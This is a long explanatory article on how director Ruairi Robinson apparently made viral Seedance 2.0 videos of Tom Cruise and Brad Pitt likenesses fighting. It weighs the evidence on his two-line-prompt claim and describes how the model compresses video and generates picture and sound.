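# How Ruairi Robinson made the Seedance 2.0 clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt

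## Who made the clip, and what tool did he use?

In February 2026, the Irish film director Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second video on X in which likenesses of the actors Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight each other. Neither actor took part. Robinson said he made it with Seedance 2.0, an AI model that generates video, using a two-line prompt, the text that tells the model what to make. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops and owns Seedance. Within days the video had spread widely, Hollywood's main trade body had denounced the tool, and people were arguing over whether two lines of text could have produced the video.

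Robinson also posted a follow-up in a similar setting, in which the two likenesses argue about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Much of the news coverage treats the two videos as one. Below, "First clip" means the 15-second fight with the caption about a two-line prompt, and "Dialogue clip" means the follow-up.

### Robinson's career

Robinson, a Dubliner born in 1978, made his name with science-fiction shorts and animation. *Fifty Percent Grey* (2001) earned him an Academy Award nomination in 2002. According to the summary on the Irish Film Institute's IFI Archive Player, it follows a dead soldier who wakes in an empty landscape and trudges from one television set to the next, each playing upbeat messages about the afterlife. *The Silent City* (2006), with Cillian Murphy in the cast, follows a group of soldiers across a post-apocalyptic wasteland. *Blinky™* (2011)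 is about a robot helper that turns murderous.

In the late 2000s, before *Blinky™*, Robinson signed on to direct a live-action version of the Japanese manga *Akira*, but the project collapsed after he left. (Corbelle Fraga's *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt* mentions only talks.) His feature film, *The Last Days on Mars*, starred Liev Schreiber, had a budget of $10.6 million and opened at Cannes in May 2013. Two years later he released *The Leviathan*, a proof-of-concept short, made to show what a full-length film could look like. It went viral and started talk of a feature.

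The First clip came from a director with long practice at making a few minutes of an invented world look convincing. His experience is compatible with every account of how he made it. Such a director knows how to describe a shot in few words and recognise a good result, and he would also have a fair idea of how to put a star's face on a stuntman.

### The post

Robinson wrote above the video, "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2." ARY News' *Brad Pitt vs Tom Cruise goes viral and Hollywood is terrified* (2026) reproduces his caption in full. He added that if the people who keep saying Hollywood is "cooked" (finished) are right, then maybe they are cooked too, and ended with "idk" ("I don't know"). He did not include the two lines or mention pictures, footage or the number of attempts.

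The date of the post is slightly uncertain. Kotaku, an American games and entertainment site, gives it as February 10, but the post embedded in its article is dated February 11. ARY News, a Pakistani broadcaster, embeds the same post, also dated February 11.

Time zones can account for this. In February, Ireland is five hours ahead of New York and eight ahead of Los Angeles. Anything posted in Dublin between midnight and 5 a.m. on the 11th went up on the 10th in New York, and anything posted before 8 a.m. went up on the 10th in Los Angeles. The stamp is the same on an American page and a Pakistani one, so it presumably follows one fixed clock rather than the publisher's local time. Neither outlet gives the hour, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

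The choice between the two days hardly matters to how Robinson made the First clip. Both fall in a week when users had already got hold of Seedance 2.0 but ByteDance had not yet formally launched it.

### Seedance 2.0 and who could use it

The first Seedance came out in June 2025. Version 2.0 accepts written instructions along with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). It returns up to 15 seconds of video with stereo sound, and the video can be multi-shot, meaning it contains cuts between camera angles. A generation is one run of the model, which produces one video. The First clip is 15 seconds long, so it would just fit into one generation.

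Accounts of the release date differ because ByteDance released the model in stages. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported that a pre-trial version entered open testing on a Saturday, which was February 7, on Jimeng, ByteDance's video-generation service in China. Asia Society's *China 5* also dates the release to February 7. Trivium China's *ByteDance's seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) described a quiet weekend rollout to "a limited group of users", which doesn't quite match "open testing". Either way, people outside the company had the model three or four days before Robinson posted.

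By Monday, February 9, they were showing off results, and one alarmed ByteDance. Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of his face and got back audio nearly identical to his real voice, though he hadn't supplied a recording. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reported the next day that the company had withdrawn the feature. Word also got out on Monday evening that a ByteDance employee had told a group of creators that the model temporarily did not accept material showing real people as its main reference. Asia Society likewise reports that ByteDance suspended uploads of real faces.

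This restriction is limited evidence about how Robinson made the first clip. If he generated the video after that Monday, and if the block worked as announced, he could not have given the model a photograph of Cruise or Pitt. But he may have generated it over the weekend and posted it later. A block on uploading famous faces also would not necessarily have stopped him from typing the actors' names.

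ByteDance's formal announcement, the last stage of the release, is dated Thursday, February 12, which matches accounts that give that day as the release date. In it, the company said it had "recently launched" the model, so the announcement does not contradict the earlier dates. ByteDance also set a lasting rule that anyone who wants to use a real person's portrait as a reference must first verify their identity or obtain legal authorisation.

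Getting access to Seedance 2.0 from outside China seems to have been harder. Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Deep Evaluation* (2026), published on February 13, noted strong interest among users in how to use the model globally and how to register Chinese accounts, which suggests that they could not easily sign up from their own countries.

A wider release took months. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed on March 16 that ByteDance had paused the model's global release. The US launch followed that spring at a Santa Monica event hosted by a group with links to the Chinese government, according to the Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*. By July, Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026) explained how to run Seedance 2.0 inside Firefly, the American company's generation service.

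ByteDance has since replaced the model with Seedance 2.5, which it introduced on July 31 in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The new version generates clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips as references. In August the company signed a copyright agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood trade body that had sent it a cease-and-desist letter in February, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Markets outside China now bring in half of Seedance's revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) cites a filmmaker on the next version, which ByteDance has not announced.

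Nobody can check Robinson's claim by typing two lines about Cruise and Pitt into Seedance 2.5 now, because it is a different model with different rules. The test would show nothing about what happened in February if the model refused, and very little if it produced a good clip.

### What "a 2 line prompt" covers

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that offers Seedance 2.5 to software developers, gives this sample prompt in its documentation: "A golden retriever running through a field of sunflowers on a sunny day". Making a video from a written prompt alone is called text-to-video. Here the model has to come up with the dog, the field, the light and the camera movement. One text-to-video example in ByteDance's announcement, a duel between two swordsmen in a rainy bamboo forest, is much closer to Robinson's subject. Its prompt is nine sentences long, a little over a hundred words,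 and specifies where the camera goes and when the action slows down.

In reference-to-video, the user supplies files along with a typed prompt. Kavan Cardoza, who makes a fantasy series for YouTube with Seedance, described his process to a reporter for an article in the Miami Herald. He photographed himself in a three-faced mask and a tattered brown jacket, used the photographs to create a stylised character, and fed the resulting images back to Seedance so that the character would look the same from shot to shot.

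The file can also be existing footage that guides the motion, which is usually called video-to-video. For example, someone could film two friends shadow-boxing in a garage and ask the model for two knights making the same moves on a beach. The model generates new images, which may include nothing from the garage, but the moves still come from the friends.

Face replacement starts from a filmed performance and keeps most of it. For example, a crew films a stunt double falling down a staircase, and an effects artist or a program puts the star's face on the double's head, leaving the fall, the staircase and the camera work unchanged. Kotaku's article on the First clip switches from the previous accusation to this one. It quotes a critic who asks whether Robinson gave Seedance filmed footage as input, then concludes that the fight was probably face replacement with a new background. Evidence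 for one of these accusations is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Robinson's caption, read literally, doesn't show which of these methods he used. "A 2 line prompt" describes the text he typed. In the software interface that Cloudflare documents for Seedance 2.5, the prompt is one field, and reference images, videos and audio clips go in separate fields. A user could type two lines, attach several videos, and still truthfully say that the prompt was two lines long.

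ByteDance's announcement contains an example of this. One of its sample prompts describes, in two short sentences, a girl who hangs up laundry, then takes another piece from the bucket and shakes it. ByteDance marks the example "I2V", for image-to-video, so the model also received a picture, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two sentences alone. Other sample prompts contain tags such as "@Image 2" that point the model to a particular upload. If Robinson's exact prompt contained such a tag, it could indicate that he uploaded a file, but the absence of a tag wouldn't settle whether he did.

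In ordinary speech, however, someone who posts a startling video and writes that it was a two-line prompt seems to be telling his audience that the two lines were all it took, and the joke about Hollywood depends on that. Many readers understood Robinson this way. ARY News wrote "No stunt doubles, no crews", and Corbelle Fraga wrote that Robinson had explained that entering the prompt was all it took. Both go further than the caption. Their reading of what Robinson meant to convey is fair, but his casual sentence never mentions other material and is not enough to show that he used none.

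The same goes for the number of tries. A user can run one prompt many times and post only the best result, and this soon became cheap. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, written after the model's wider release, lists a price of $0.30 per second of finished video through outside providers. At that rate, a 15-second generation costs $4.50, and twenty cost $90.

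## What do the fifteen seconds show, and what can be heard?

### The First clip from start to finish

In the First clip, the likenesses of Cruise and Pitt face each other some distance apart, then run together and start throwing punches. Corbelle Fraga describes a fierce exchange between evenly matched opponents that ends abruptly at 15 seconds. mxdwn (2026), an entertainment news site, adds that the men also duck, and that Cruise finishes the fight with a roundhouse kick, a pivoting kick swung in from the side.

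Only mxdwn mentions a kick. Its account and Corbelle Fraga's could both be right if the kick comes just before the video stops. The mxdwn writer would then have taken it as the end of the fight, while Corbelle Fraga would have noticed that nothing followed.

*When Pitt Fought Cruise*, an article in the Hollywood trade newsletter The Ankler, describes the faces more closely. Pitt steps forward and his jaw tightens, while Cruise stands coiled opposite him. A punch lands and a counterattack follows. The article doesn't identify which of Robinson's videos it describes, but it mentions no speech, which is weak evidence for the First clip.

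Writers disagree about where the fight takes place. mxdwn puts it on the balcony of a downtown building, and Corbelle Fraga on a battered bridge. TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* (2026) also describes a bridge, or the ruins of one. Stenzel (2026), in Entertainment Weekly's *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt leaves Hollywood flabbergasted*, places it on a Los Angeles overpass. Others describe a rooftop, including the American television programme Inside Edition, which noted an "almost apocalyptic backdrop" in *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026).

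Some of these writers may have watched different videos, but that can't fully explain why their descriptions differ. mxdwn, Corbelle Fraga and Stenzel all connect their descriptions to the caption about a two-line prompt, yet they name a balcony, a bridge and an overpass. Most likely, the men fight on a raised stretch of damaged concrete with a city behind it, and little in the picture shows what structure the concrete is part of.

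Only Stenzel identifies the city as Los Angeles. The filmmaking site No Film School called it nondescript in *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm*. If the model invented the city, "Los Angeles" would be correct only if Robinson asked for it in his prompt.

Both men wear black, according to No Film School, and the concrete around them is bare. The light is low. The broadcasting trade site TVBEurope described a "gloomy backdrop" in *AI-created clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise goes viral, draws criticism*. The Ankler called the lighting "metallic and grand", like the climax of an action thriller.

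### Camera and cuts

The first clip has multiple shots. No Film School liked the multiple angles and the energy of the sweeping camera but complained of "too many edits", without saying how many there were. A count would be useful because faces, clothes and background have to match across each cut, and a video model can easily get this wrong.

In an essay for Stage 32, a networking site for film workers, Joshua Young writes that the clip has "no shot-to-shot continuity". Young has spent more than twenty years in the industry, much of it in post-production. He gives no example of a face or a jacket that changes. He does recall spending hours adjusting one actor's eyeline across three consecutive shots, and says that current AI tools don't offer that level of control. His complaint may be more about what a director can do with the tool than about a visible mistake in this clip.

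Aron Peterson, a software developer who has also worked in film production and visual effects, paid more attention to how the camera moves. Kotaku (2026) quotes him as saying that video generators are really bad at realistic camera moves, "especially handheld shaky cam", whereas in this clip "we can see the camera movement". He seems to mean that the picture has the small, irregular shake of a handheld camera, which he took as a sign that someone had filmed the fight. The shake is compatible with the sweeping camera that No Film School describes, since a handheld camera can shake while the operator carries it in an arc around two fighters.

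### The punches

Performers in a film fight stop a punch short or throw it past the other person's face, and the director puts the camera where the gap won't show. In the First clip, the gap shows at least some of the time. *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham* (Redmond, 2026) quotes Peterson's observation that the two men pull their punches and are "sometimes acting hit when there is a clear missed punch".

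The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* slightly overstated Peterson's point when it reported him as saying that none of the punches land. He said they "sometimes" don't, so some may connect.

No Film School also noticed the pulled punches, and found them "kind of funny when no real people are involved". Its article describes the clip as something people had been texting each other the day before, so the writer almost certainly noticed them independently of Peterson, who published on February 18. Two people with some knowledge of film-making spotted the same flaw separately, so it is probably real. Their agreement doesn't establish whether it came from stuntmen protecting each other's jaws or from a model trained on films full of such punches.

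The writers disagreed more about the choreography as a whole than about its details. Kotaku said the fight appeared well choreographed. No Film School compared it to television and said it looked as though no professional had planned it, but also praised its fluidity. Together, these accounts roughly describe bodies moving smoothly through an ordinary sequence of punches and ducks.

### Sound in the First clip

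Cruise and Pitt almost certainly don't speak in the first clip. Stenzel describes the follow-up as a fight in a similar location, "this time with dialogue". *Viral Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI-generated fight scene* (2026), a column in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, also says that "subsequent clips" added dialogue. Neither says outright that the men are silent in the first one, but mxdwn and Corbelle Fraga describe the whole fight without mentioning a spoken word, and they would probably have mentioned Pitt shouting about Jeffrey Epstein if they had heard it.

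SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, condemned the unauthorised use of members' "voices and likenesses", but its statement is not evidence that anyone talks in this video. TechRadar printed the statement alongside an account of the fight, but the union was accusing Seedance 2.0 in general.

Much less is known about effects and music. TechRadar lists audio, along with location, set design and choreography, among the parts of the video that people would normally handle. The article embeds a repost by Rhett Reese, who co-wrote the *Deadpool* films, and Stenzel identifies the video Reese shared as the first one. So the First clip probably has a soundtrack, which would be normal for a model that generates stereo sound with its video. TechRadar doesn't say whether that soundtrack contains sound effects, music or both.

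### The Dialogue clip

Robinson posted the Dialogue clip on February 11, the same date as the First clip, with the caption "Jeffrey Epstein knew too much". *Artificial intelligence and how far it can go* (2026), from the Greek news outlet Proto Thema, includes the post and describes the two men fighting on a rooftop while everything around them collapses.

This video also lasts 15 seconds, according to The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026). Pitt's likeness shouts, "You killed Jeffrey Epstein, you animal. He was a good man." Cruise's likeness replies that Epstein "knew too much about our Russia operations" and had to die, and that Pitt will now die too. Cruise then forces Pitt to the ground. The first clip also ends with Cruise on top, if mxdwn is right about the kick.

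The two speeches total 28 words, which would take about eleven seconds at an ordinary speaking pace and seven or eight even if the men shouted quickly. Talk must therefore fill about half of the Dialogue clip or more, leaving less time for wordless fighting than in the First clip. The speeches also make the clip a short dramatic scene with a motive and a threat.

Stenzel thought Pitt's voice "strikingly similar" to the real one and Cruise's similarly realistic. The National's columnist called the dialogue in the later clips "near pitch-perfect". Both journalists already knew whom they were supposed to be hearing, and a familiar face makes a voice easier to accept. A fairer test would be to play the voices without the picture to people who hadn't seen the video.

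The Dialogue clip also has music. RTÉ (2026), Ireland's public broadcaster, describes a choreographed fight on top of a high-rise building, with dialogue, sweeping camera movements and "atmospheric music". The article presents this as the clip that started the controversy, but it embeds the post with the Epstein caption. Its description is therefore good evidence about the Dialogue clip, but it doesn't settle what is unknown about the First clip's sound.

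Other reports merge the two videos more thoroughly. *Brad Pitt versus Tom Cruise*, Trabucchi's article for the Italian business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*, describes a single fight with background noise and the Epstein argument, then quotes Robinson's caption about the two-line prompt as if it belonged to that video. The Times also attributes the scene with the speeches to the two-line prompt.

Robinson wrote the caption for a fight in which, as far as anyone reports, nobody talks. When the caption is mistakenly attached to the Dialogue clip, it implies that two lines of text also produced two recognisable voices speaking specific dialogue in turn. That may be true, but the caption is not evidence for it.

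### Zombies, robots and other variations

RTÉ mentions later videos by Robinson in which Cruise and Pitt fight zombie ninjas and robots. In *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video’s next big hope*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) treats the digital Cruise as the star of the whole series, with Pitt, humanoid robots and zombies as his opponents.

The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune gives the most specific comparison of Robinson's variations in *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning* (2026). It reports that the dialogue, camera angles and details of the characters differ, while the desolate setting and core choreography stay the same. It doesn't mention zombies or robots, so it isn't clear whether the videos featuring them also repeat the moves.

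Repeated choreography is surprising in videos from a short prompt, because a model given only the instruction that two men fight on a roof can invent a different fight each time. If the same moves recur from new angles, something probably carried them over from one generation to the next. That could be the footage of stuntmen that Peterson suspects, a more detailed prompt, or an earlier result that Robinson fed back into the model. But the newspaper doesn't list the recurring moves, and two fistfights on the same concrete could look alike to a reporter even if the moves differ.

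### How film writers judged it

The critic Nick Schager gave the warmest review in The Daily Beast's *Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt AI Fight Is Hollywood’s Worst Nightmare*, calling the video "bruising" and "jaw-dropping" and polished enough to pass for real. Reese was "blown away" by the first clip "because it is so professional". Kotaku conceded that it looked competently shot and appropriately lit. Other AI video tools had struggled to achieve this, which was part of why the site doubted Robinson's story.

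No Film School gives the most useful verdict because it separates what works from what doesn't. It says the fluidity and lighting come "startlingly close" to an expensive studio action film. But the faces or bodies sometimes look slightly wrong ("uncanny valley stuff", meaning the unease people feel at an almost-human figure), the cutting is frantic and the roof is dull. The writer estimates that the technology does 90% of the job and that the last 10% is the hard part.

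The writer also suspects that the clip would fall apart with natural costumes and recognisable landmarks. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because two men in black leave few details of clothing to compare across a cut, and viewers can't spot a misplaced building in a city they don't recognise. Whether or not Robinson intended it, the empty roof also avoids the problem of keeping a crowd consistent. Pulliam-Moore found continuity mistakes in the busier scenes of *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, a short film that the Chinese director Jia Zhangke made with Seedance 2.0, where people in the distance occasionally blink in and out of sight.

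Pulliam-Moore admired the movement in Robinson's videos, which he thought came close to passing for choreography, and he credited Seedance with "stronger sound design" than its rivals. He still called the results "slop" because, in his view, AI video comes from a process without direct artistic intent. Someone can accept his view of the movement and still reject that definition of slop, particularly when the person writing the prompt is an experienced director.

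Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, was harsher. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* quotes her remark to The New York Times, "I haven't seen anything good yet." She also called it all "garbage". She was responding to the wave of Seedance videos in general, so her comment is weak evidence of how well this fight works.

Young and No Film School argue more narrowly, and more convincingly, that 15 seconds is too short to test most of what film-making involves. Young notes that the First clip has no story arc or character development. No Film School's writer won't worry until someone sustains a story for at least five minutes. With Seedance 2.0, that would take at least twenty full-length generations, and the two men's faces would have to stay the same in all of them.

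## What has Robinson said about making it?

Robinson has said little publicly about how he made the videos, and much of that was in jest. His known remarks are the caption about a two-line prompt, one other caption, a reply to his critics and a short newspaper interview. Reporters have often paraphrased his account, and they tend to claim more than he did.

### The posts in February

The caption on the Dialogue clip, "Jeffrey Epstein knew too much", only echoes Cruise's line in the video. Proto Thema reproduces the post, which doesn't mention a prompt or Seedance. The Express Tribune describes the variations that followed but quotes no explanation from Robinson.

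The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) describes one of the later videos, in which Pitt spars with a sword-wielding "zombie ninja". The quotation marks may mean that the phrase is Robinson's own, but the article doesn't quote him on how he made these videos. RTÉ's writer saw them as a demonstration of how simple the tool is, with new scenes appearing "in an instant", but didn't attribute that impression to Robinson.

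Robinson replied to the backlash in a post, writing that "Today's question" was "should i be killed for typing 2 lines and pressing a button". The New Daily's *Clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting causes massive Hollywood backlash* (2026) quoted the post on February 16, so he wrote it within about five days of posting the First clip.

This reply is the closest Robinson has come to saying that text alone produced the fight. In the caption he described the prompt, but in the reply he lists two things he did. If he also uploaded footage of two men fighting, he left out the most important step. But he was mocking people's anger, and the joke works better the less he seems to have done. The reply is moderate evidence that he used only text, but a source video that matched the clip move for move would easily outweigh it.

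Reporters soon stated Robinson's claims more strongly than he had. On February 13, Deseret News (2026) wrote that Robinson said he gave Seedance "only" a two-line prompt and that the tool generated the scene "entirely on its own". Neither phrase is in his posts. IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* (2026) opens by mentioning two lines of text and adds, "That is all it took."

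The New York Times described the two lines as a "two-sentence prompt". But a line ends wherever the text box does, so two lines in a wide box could hold four short sentences or a single long one.

Something similar had happened with Robinson's earlier music video for "The Blue Stone", by the electronic musician Steve Moore. The trade magazine shots introduced its interview with him, *How Ruairi Robinson used AI to dance with death*, by saying that he created the video "entirely using AI". In the interview, Robinson said he made it "using mostly AI" and described the editing and effects work he did afterwards.

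On February 18, Aron Peterson publicly challenged Robinson to say whether he had also given the model footage of stuntmen and pictures of faces. According to The A.V. Club, Peterson wrote that it was now up to Seedance and Robinson to respond. Neither that article nor the one in Kotaku reports an answer.

Robinson's silence is weak evidence against him, partly because it isn't clear how many journalists contacted him. Neither outlet mentions doing so. Stenzel, who wrote about the videos before Peterson's challenge, asked ByteDance and the two actors' representatives for comment but doesn't mention asking Robinson.

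### The Times interview

Robinson spoke to The Times in March 2026, apparently in his only interview about the videos. He said he made the clip "as a dumb joke" and that his reaction was "Oh shit". In the article, this reaction comes right after the description of what the model produced, so he was probably talking about his first sight of the result. Surprise would fit a quick experiment better than a planned face replacement, where he would have known roughly what to expect, but the only evidence that he was surprised is his own account, given a month later.

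He also said that a lot of people "had their heads in the sand" about what was clearly coming. As an example, he asked why the makers of a Marvel film would spend seven months running complex simulations of water or a tidal wave when a prompt could generate something comparable in minutes.

In such a simulation, a program calculates how the water moves from one frame to the next. Artists adjust the settings and run it again until the wave looks right. Robinson told *shots* that he spent two years on the visual effects for *ICE*, a short he filmed in Iceland, and called the work "torture". He said his other shorts each took a year or two of effects work, but that with AI he "went through insufficient pain".

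His example is persuasive about time but less so about control. A supervisor who likes a simulated wave can keep it and ask for a different camera angle, whereas a new prompt may produce a different wave. "Comparable" may therefore be accurate for a single shot seen once but not for a sequence that goes through months of revisions.

The rest of the account in The Times is in the reporter's words, including that Robinson typed a two-line prompt and that the video arrived "minutes later". The reporter may well have got both details from him, but the article doesn't quote him on either. RADII's *AI Gone Wild* suggested a shorter wait, "likely under 1 minute", which reads like a guess. Both figures cover only the time the model took to return a video, and Robinson could have spent much longer on versions he discarded.

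The reporter also paraphrases him as saying that he only wanted to give the industry a jolt and wasn't trying to write cinema's obituary. That is a more serious purpose than a dumb joke. He may have had both in mind, or he may have made the video for fun and saw a serious point in it only after Hollywood reacted.

Robinson had expressed similar opinions earlier, when he spoke to shots. He thought people were beginning to realise that the technology wasn't going away, and he called it "both exciting and scary". He said he would much prefer to be shooting live action, and he worried about what AI meant for it. He also complained of insults on Twitter, now X, and said people had never been angry with him before just for testing new technology. He made the same complaint jokingly in his reply about being killed for pressing a button.

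The Times article doesn't mention the accusation about stuntmen, although it had been in the press since February. So readers can't tell whether the reporter asked about it.

### Which clip came from the two lines?

The Times says the Dialogue clip came from the two-line prompt, but Robinson connected the two lines with the First clip in his caption. The caption is better evidence because he wrote it himself, at the time, and attached it to the video it describes.

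Trabucchi had made the same attribution as the newspaper, but that hardly strengthens the claim, because reporters could easily make the same mistake independently. Robinson posted both videos within about a day, both last 15 seconds, and the one with the speeches soon became more popular. According to Stenzel, it had more than 3 million views by the evening of February 13, compared with more than 1.4 million for the First clip. A reporter looking for the viral clip would quite likely have found the wrong one.

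On the other hand, the reporter for The Times had spoken to Robinson, who may have said that the Dialogue clip took two lines as well. The speeches' 28 words run to about 140 characters, or roughly two lines of a printed page, before he had named the fighters or mentioned a roof. Two lines would therefore be a tight fit if Robinson typed the speeches in full, unless his text box was wide. They would be plenty if he only asked for an argument about Epstein and the model made up the words, which would mean the model wrote part of the dumb joke.

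The motive given in The Times, "as a dumb joke", also refers to the video in which the actors fight over Epstein's death, and it suits that video well. Nobody quotes Robinson on why he made the First clip. The closest thing to an explanation is its caption, which pokes fun at people who say Hollywood is finished. He probably made both clips in the same spirit, since he posted them so close together.

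### What he has not disclosed

Robinson spoke frankly about his methods when *shots* interviewed him about "The Blue Stone", which reimagines the medieval image of skeletons leading the living in a dance. He compared the whole job to a three-day bender. He said he typed all kinds of prompts and ran several sessions at once in different browser tabs, saving the good shots and changing the prompts when the results weren't what he wanted. Then he edited the footage, added effects and adjusted the colours in DaVinci Resolve, an editing program. He used Filmbox to add grain and the soft glow that bright areas have on photographic film.

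He has given no such account of the fight videos. Five things are missing.

Without the exact two-line prompt, nobody can tell whether Robinson typed the actors' names, described particular moves or asked for cuts between camera angles. It is also unclear whether he wrote the speeches in the Dialogue clip.

In his known statements, Robinson has not said whether he uploaded reference images, video or sound. According to RADII, users could give the model up to 12 files, and a reference video could last up to 15 seconds. A single video could therefore have covered the full length of the First clip.

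Pictures of the actors are a separate matter, because of the block on uploading real faces. But by February 8, before word of the block got out, the martial arts actor Scott Adkins had come across his likeness in a Seedance video, according to IBTimes UK. "I don't remember shooting this," he wrote. His case shows that recognisable actors could appear in the model's output that weekend, but not whether the person who made the video uploaded a photograph or just typed his name.

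The later videos show that Robinson ran the model several times, but he hasn't said how many attempts went into any one video. For "The Blue Stone", he generated a lot and kept a little. If he did the same here, the caption could still be true, but the first clip would show Seedance 2.0 at its best rather than what it usually did with a two-line prompt.

**Editing and added sound.** Robinson's work on "The Blue Stone" shows that he was used to finishing AI footage by hand. For "Boots", a music video based on a Rudyard Kipling poem, he also used generative AI to create the song, the images and a singer who lip-syncs in the middle of a war, according to Promonews' *Fabricated Girls 'Boots' by Ruairi Robinson* (2025). He could easily have replaced the soundtrack on a 15-second fight.

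The New York Times describes "crisp sound effects and haunting music" in the video it connects with the short prompt. It mentions no speech, so it is probably describing the First clip. Robinson hasn't said whether the music came from Seedance or he added it. The model generates stereo sound, so he didn't need to add any, and he may not have bothered for a joke. He may not have edited the video either, because Seedance 2.0 can add cuts by itself.

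Robinson posted the clip from outside China before the formal launch, when foreign users seem to have had trouble signing up. He may have got access through a Chinese account, a friend's login, an outside service or an invitation. According to IBTimes UK, ByteDance said that film and television professionals had helped it test the model before the release. Robinson, an Oscar-nominated director with a record of AI videos, would have been an obvious person to ask.

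There is no evidence that Robinson was one of those testers. Whether he was matters because an invited tester might have had different upload rules from the public, and possibly help from the company. It would also bear on Peterson's suspicion that the first clip was marketing.

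## How can two lines of text produce an edited fight scene with sound?

ByteDance's Seed research team has disclosed less about each new version of its video model. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) explains the design, the training footage and the handling of prompts at length. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes more briefly how the team added sound. *Seedance 2.0* (April 2026), the paper on the model Robinson named, consists almost entirely of test results. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists that model's architecture, size, training data and methods as undisclosed.

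Most of what follows therefore describes version 1.0. Much of it probably still holds for 2.0, because companies rarely abandon a working design after eight months. Outsiders can check only a few parts, though.

### Compressing the video

A 15-second video at 24 frames per second has 360 frames. At 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the frames contain about 995 million numbers. Generating all of them directly would be extremely slow, so version 1.0 works on a compressed form of the video.

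A separate network, called a variational autoencoder, compresses the video. Its encoder turns each block of video, 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and four frames long, into 48 numbers. The original block holds 4 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the compressed video is 64 times smaller. A 15-second video at 720p becomes 90 steps in time, each with 45 rows and 80 columns of blocks, for a total of 324,000 blocks, or about 15.6 million numbers. (The encoder treats the first frame separately, which changes the total slightly.) At the end, a decoder turns the blocks back into pixels. Any detail the decoder can't rebuild will be missing from the finished video, however good the rest of the system is.

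ByteDance hasn't published the block size for 2.0, but a reseller's price list seems to reveal it. Atlas Cloud charges by the "token" and, on its page *Seedance 2.0 Text-to-Video*, calculates the number of tokens as height × width × seconds × 24, divided by 1,024, which is 4 × 16 × 16. A 15-second video at 720p comes to exactly 324,000 tokens. ByteDance could have kept an old billing formula after changing the model, but the simpler explanation is that it kept the same block size.

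### Turning noise into video

Generation starts with random numbers in every block. Over a series of steps, the model changes them until they describe a video.

ByteDance trained version 1.0 to do this with a method called flow matching. In its usual form, a program takes a real clip in compressed form and mixes it with random noise:

mixture = (1 − *t*) × clip + *t* × noise

Here *t* runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a caption describing the clip. It has to predict the "velocity", noise − clip, which is the direction the mixture moves as *t* rises. Following that direction backwards leads to the clean clip.

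Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8 and the matching noise value is −0.4. Halfway, at *t* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2. The velocity is the noise minus the original, or −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Stepping back by half a unit of *t* gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the original value. When a user generates a new video there is no original, so the network must estimate the velocity from the surrounding numbers and the text. At the start almost everything is noise, and most of the information comes from the text. The early steps determine broad features, such as where two men stand, and the later steps determine details such as jackets and knuckles.

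A language model turns the words into a list of vectors for the network. The network is a transformer, which lets each piece of data draw on information from other pieces. Its layers alternate between spatial and temporal. Spatial layers connect the blocks within one moment to each other and to the text, so they can put a man called Brad Pitt on the left of the picture. Temporal layers connect blocks across time, without the text, and help him stay the same man from one moment to the next. All 90 time steps go through the network together, so a punch and the flinch that follows it take shape at the same time.

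Version 1.0 first made a video at 480p, and a second model, the refiner, enlarged it to 720p or 1080p and added fine texture. ByteDance calls both 480p and 720p "native" in 2.0 but doesn't explain the term. It may mean that 720p no longer needs the refiner.

Because each video starts from random noise, one prompt can produce many different videos. Cloudflare's developer instructions, *Seedance 2.0*, include a setting called the seed, a number that fixes the noise so that a user can repeat a result. In image and video generators generally, keeping the seed and changing a few words often produces a similar layout. If the service Robinson used let him set a seed, reusing it may be another reason The Express Tribune saw choreography recur in his variations.

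ByteDance sped up the 1.0 model by training a copy to get similar results in far fewer steps. The copy generated five seconds of 1080p video in 41.4 seconds on NVIDIA L20 hardware. At that rate, 15 seconds of video would take about two minutes. The Times wrote that Robinson's video arrived "minutes later", which is roughly consistent with that estimate, though he used a different model on unknown hardware.

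### Generating the sound

Seedance 1.5 was the first version of Seedance with joint audio-video generation, which produces picture and sound in one run. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro*, the model has one branch for the picture, another for the sound, and a module that passes information between them. The picture and sound can adjust to each other while both are still partly noise, so a thud can fall on the frame where a fist meets a jaw without anyone adding it afterwards. ByteDance captioned the sound as well as the picture in its training clips.

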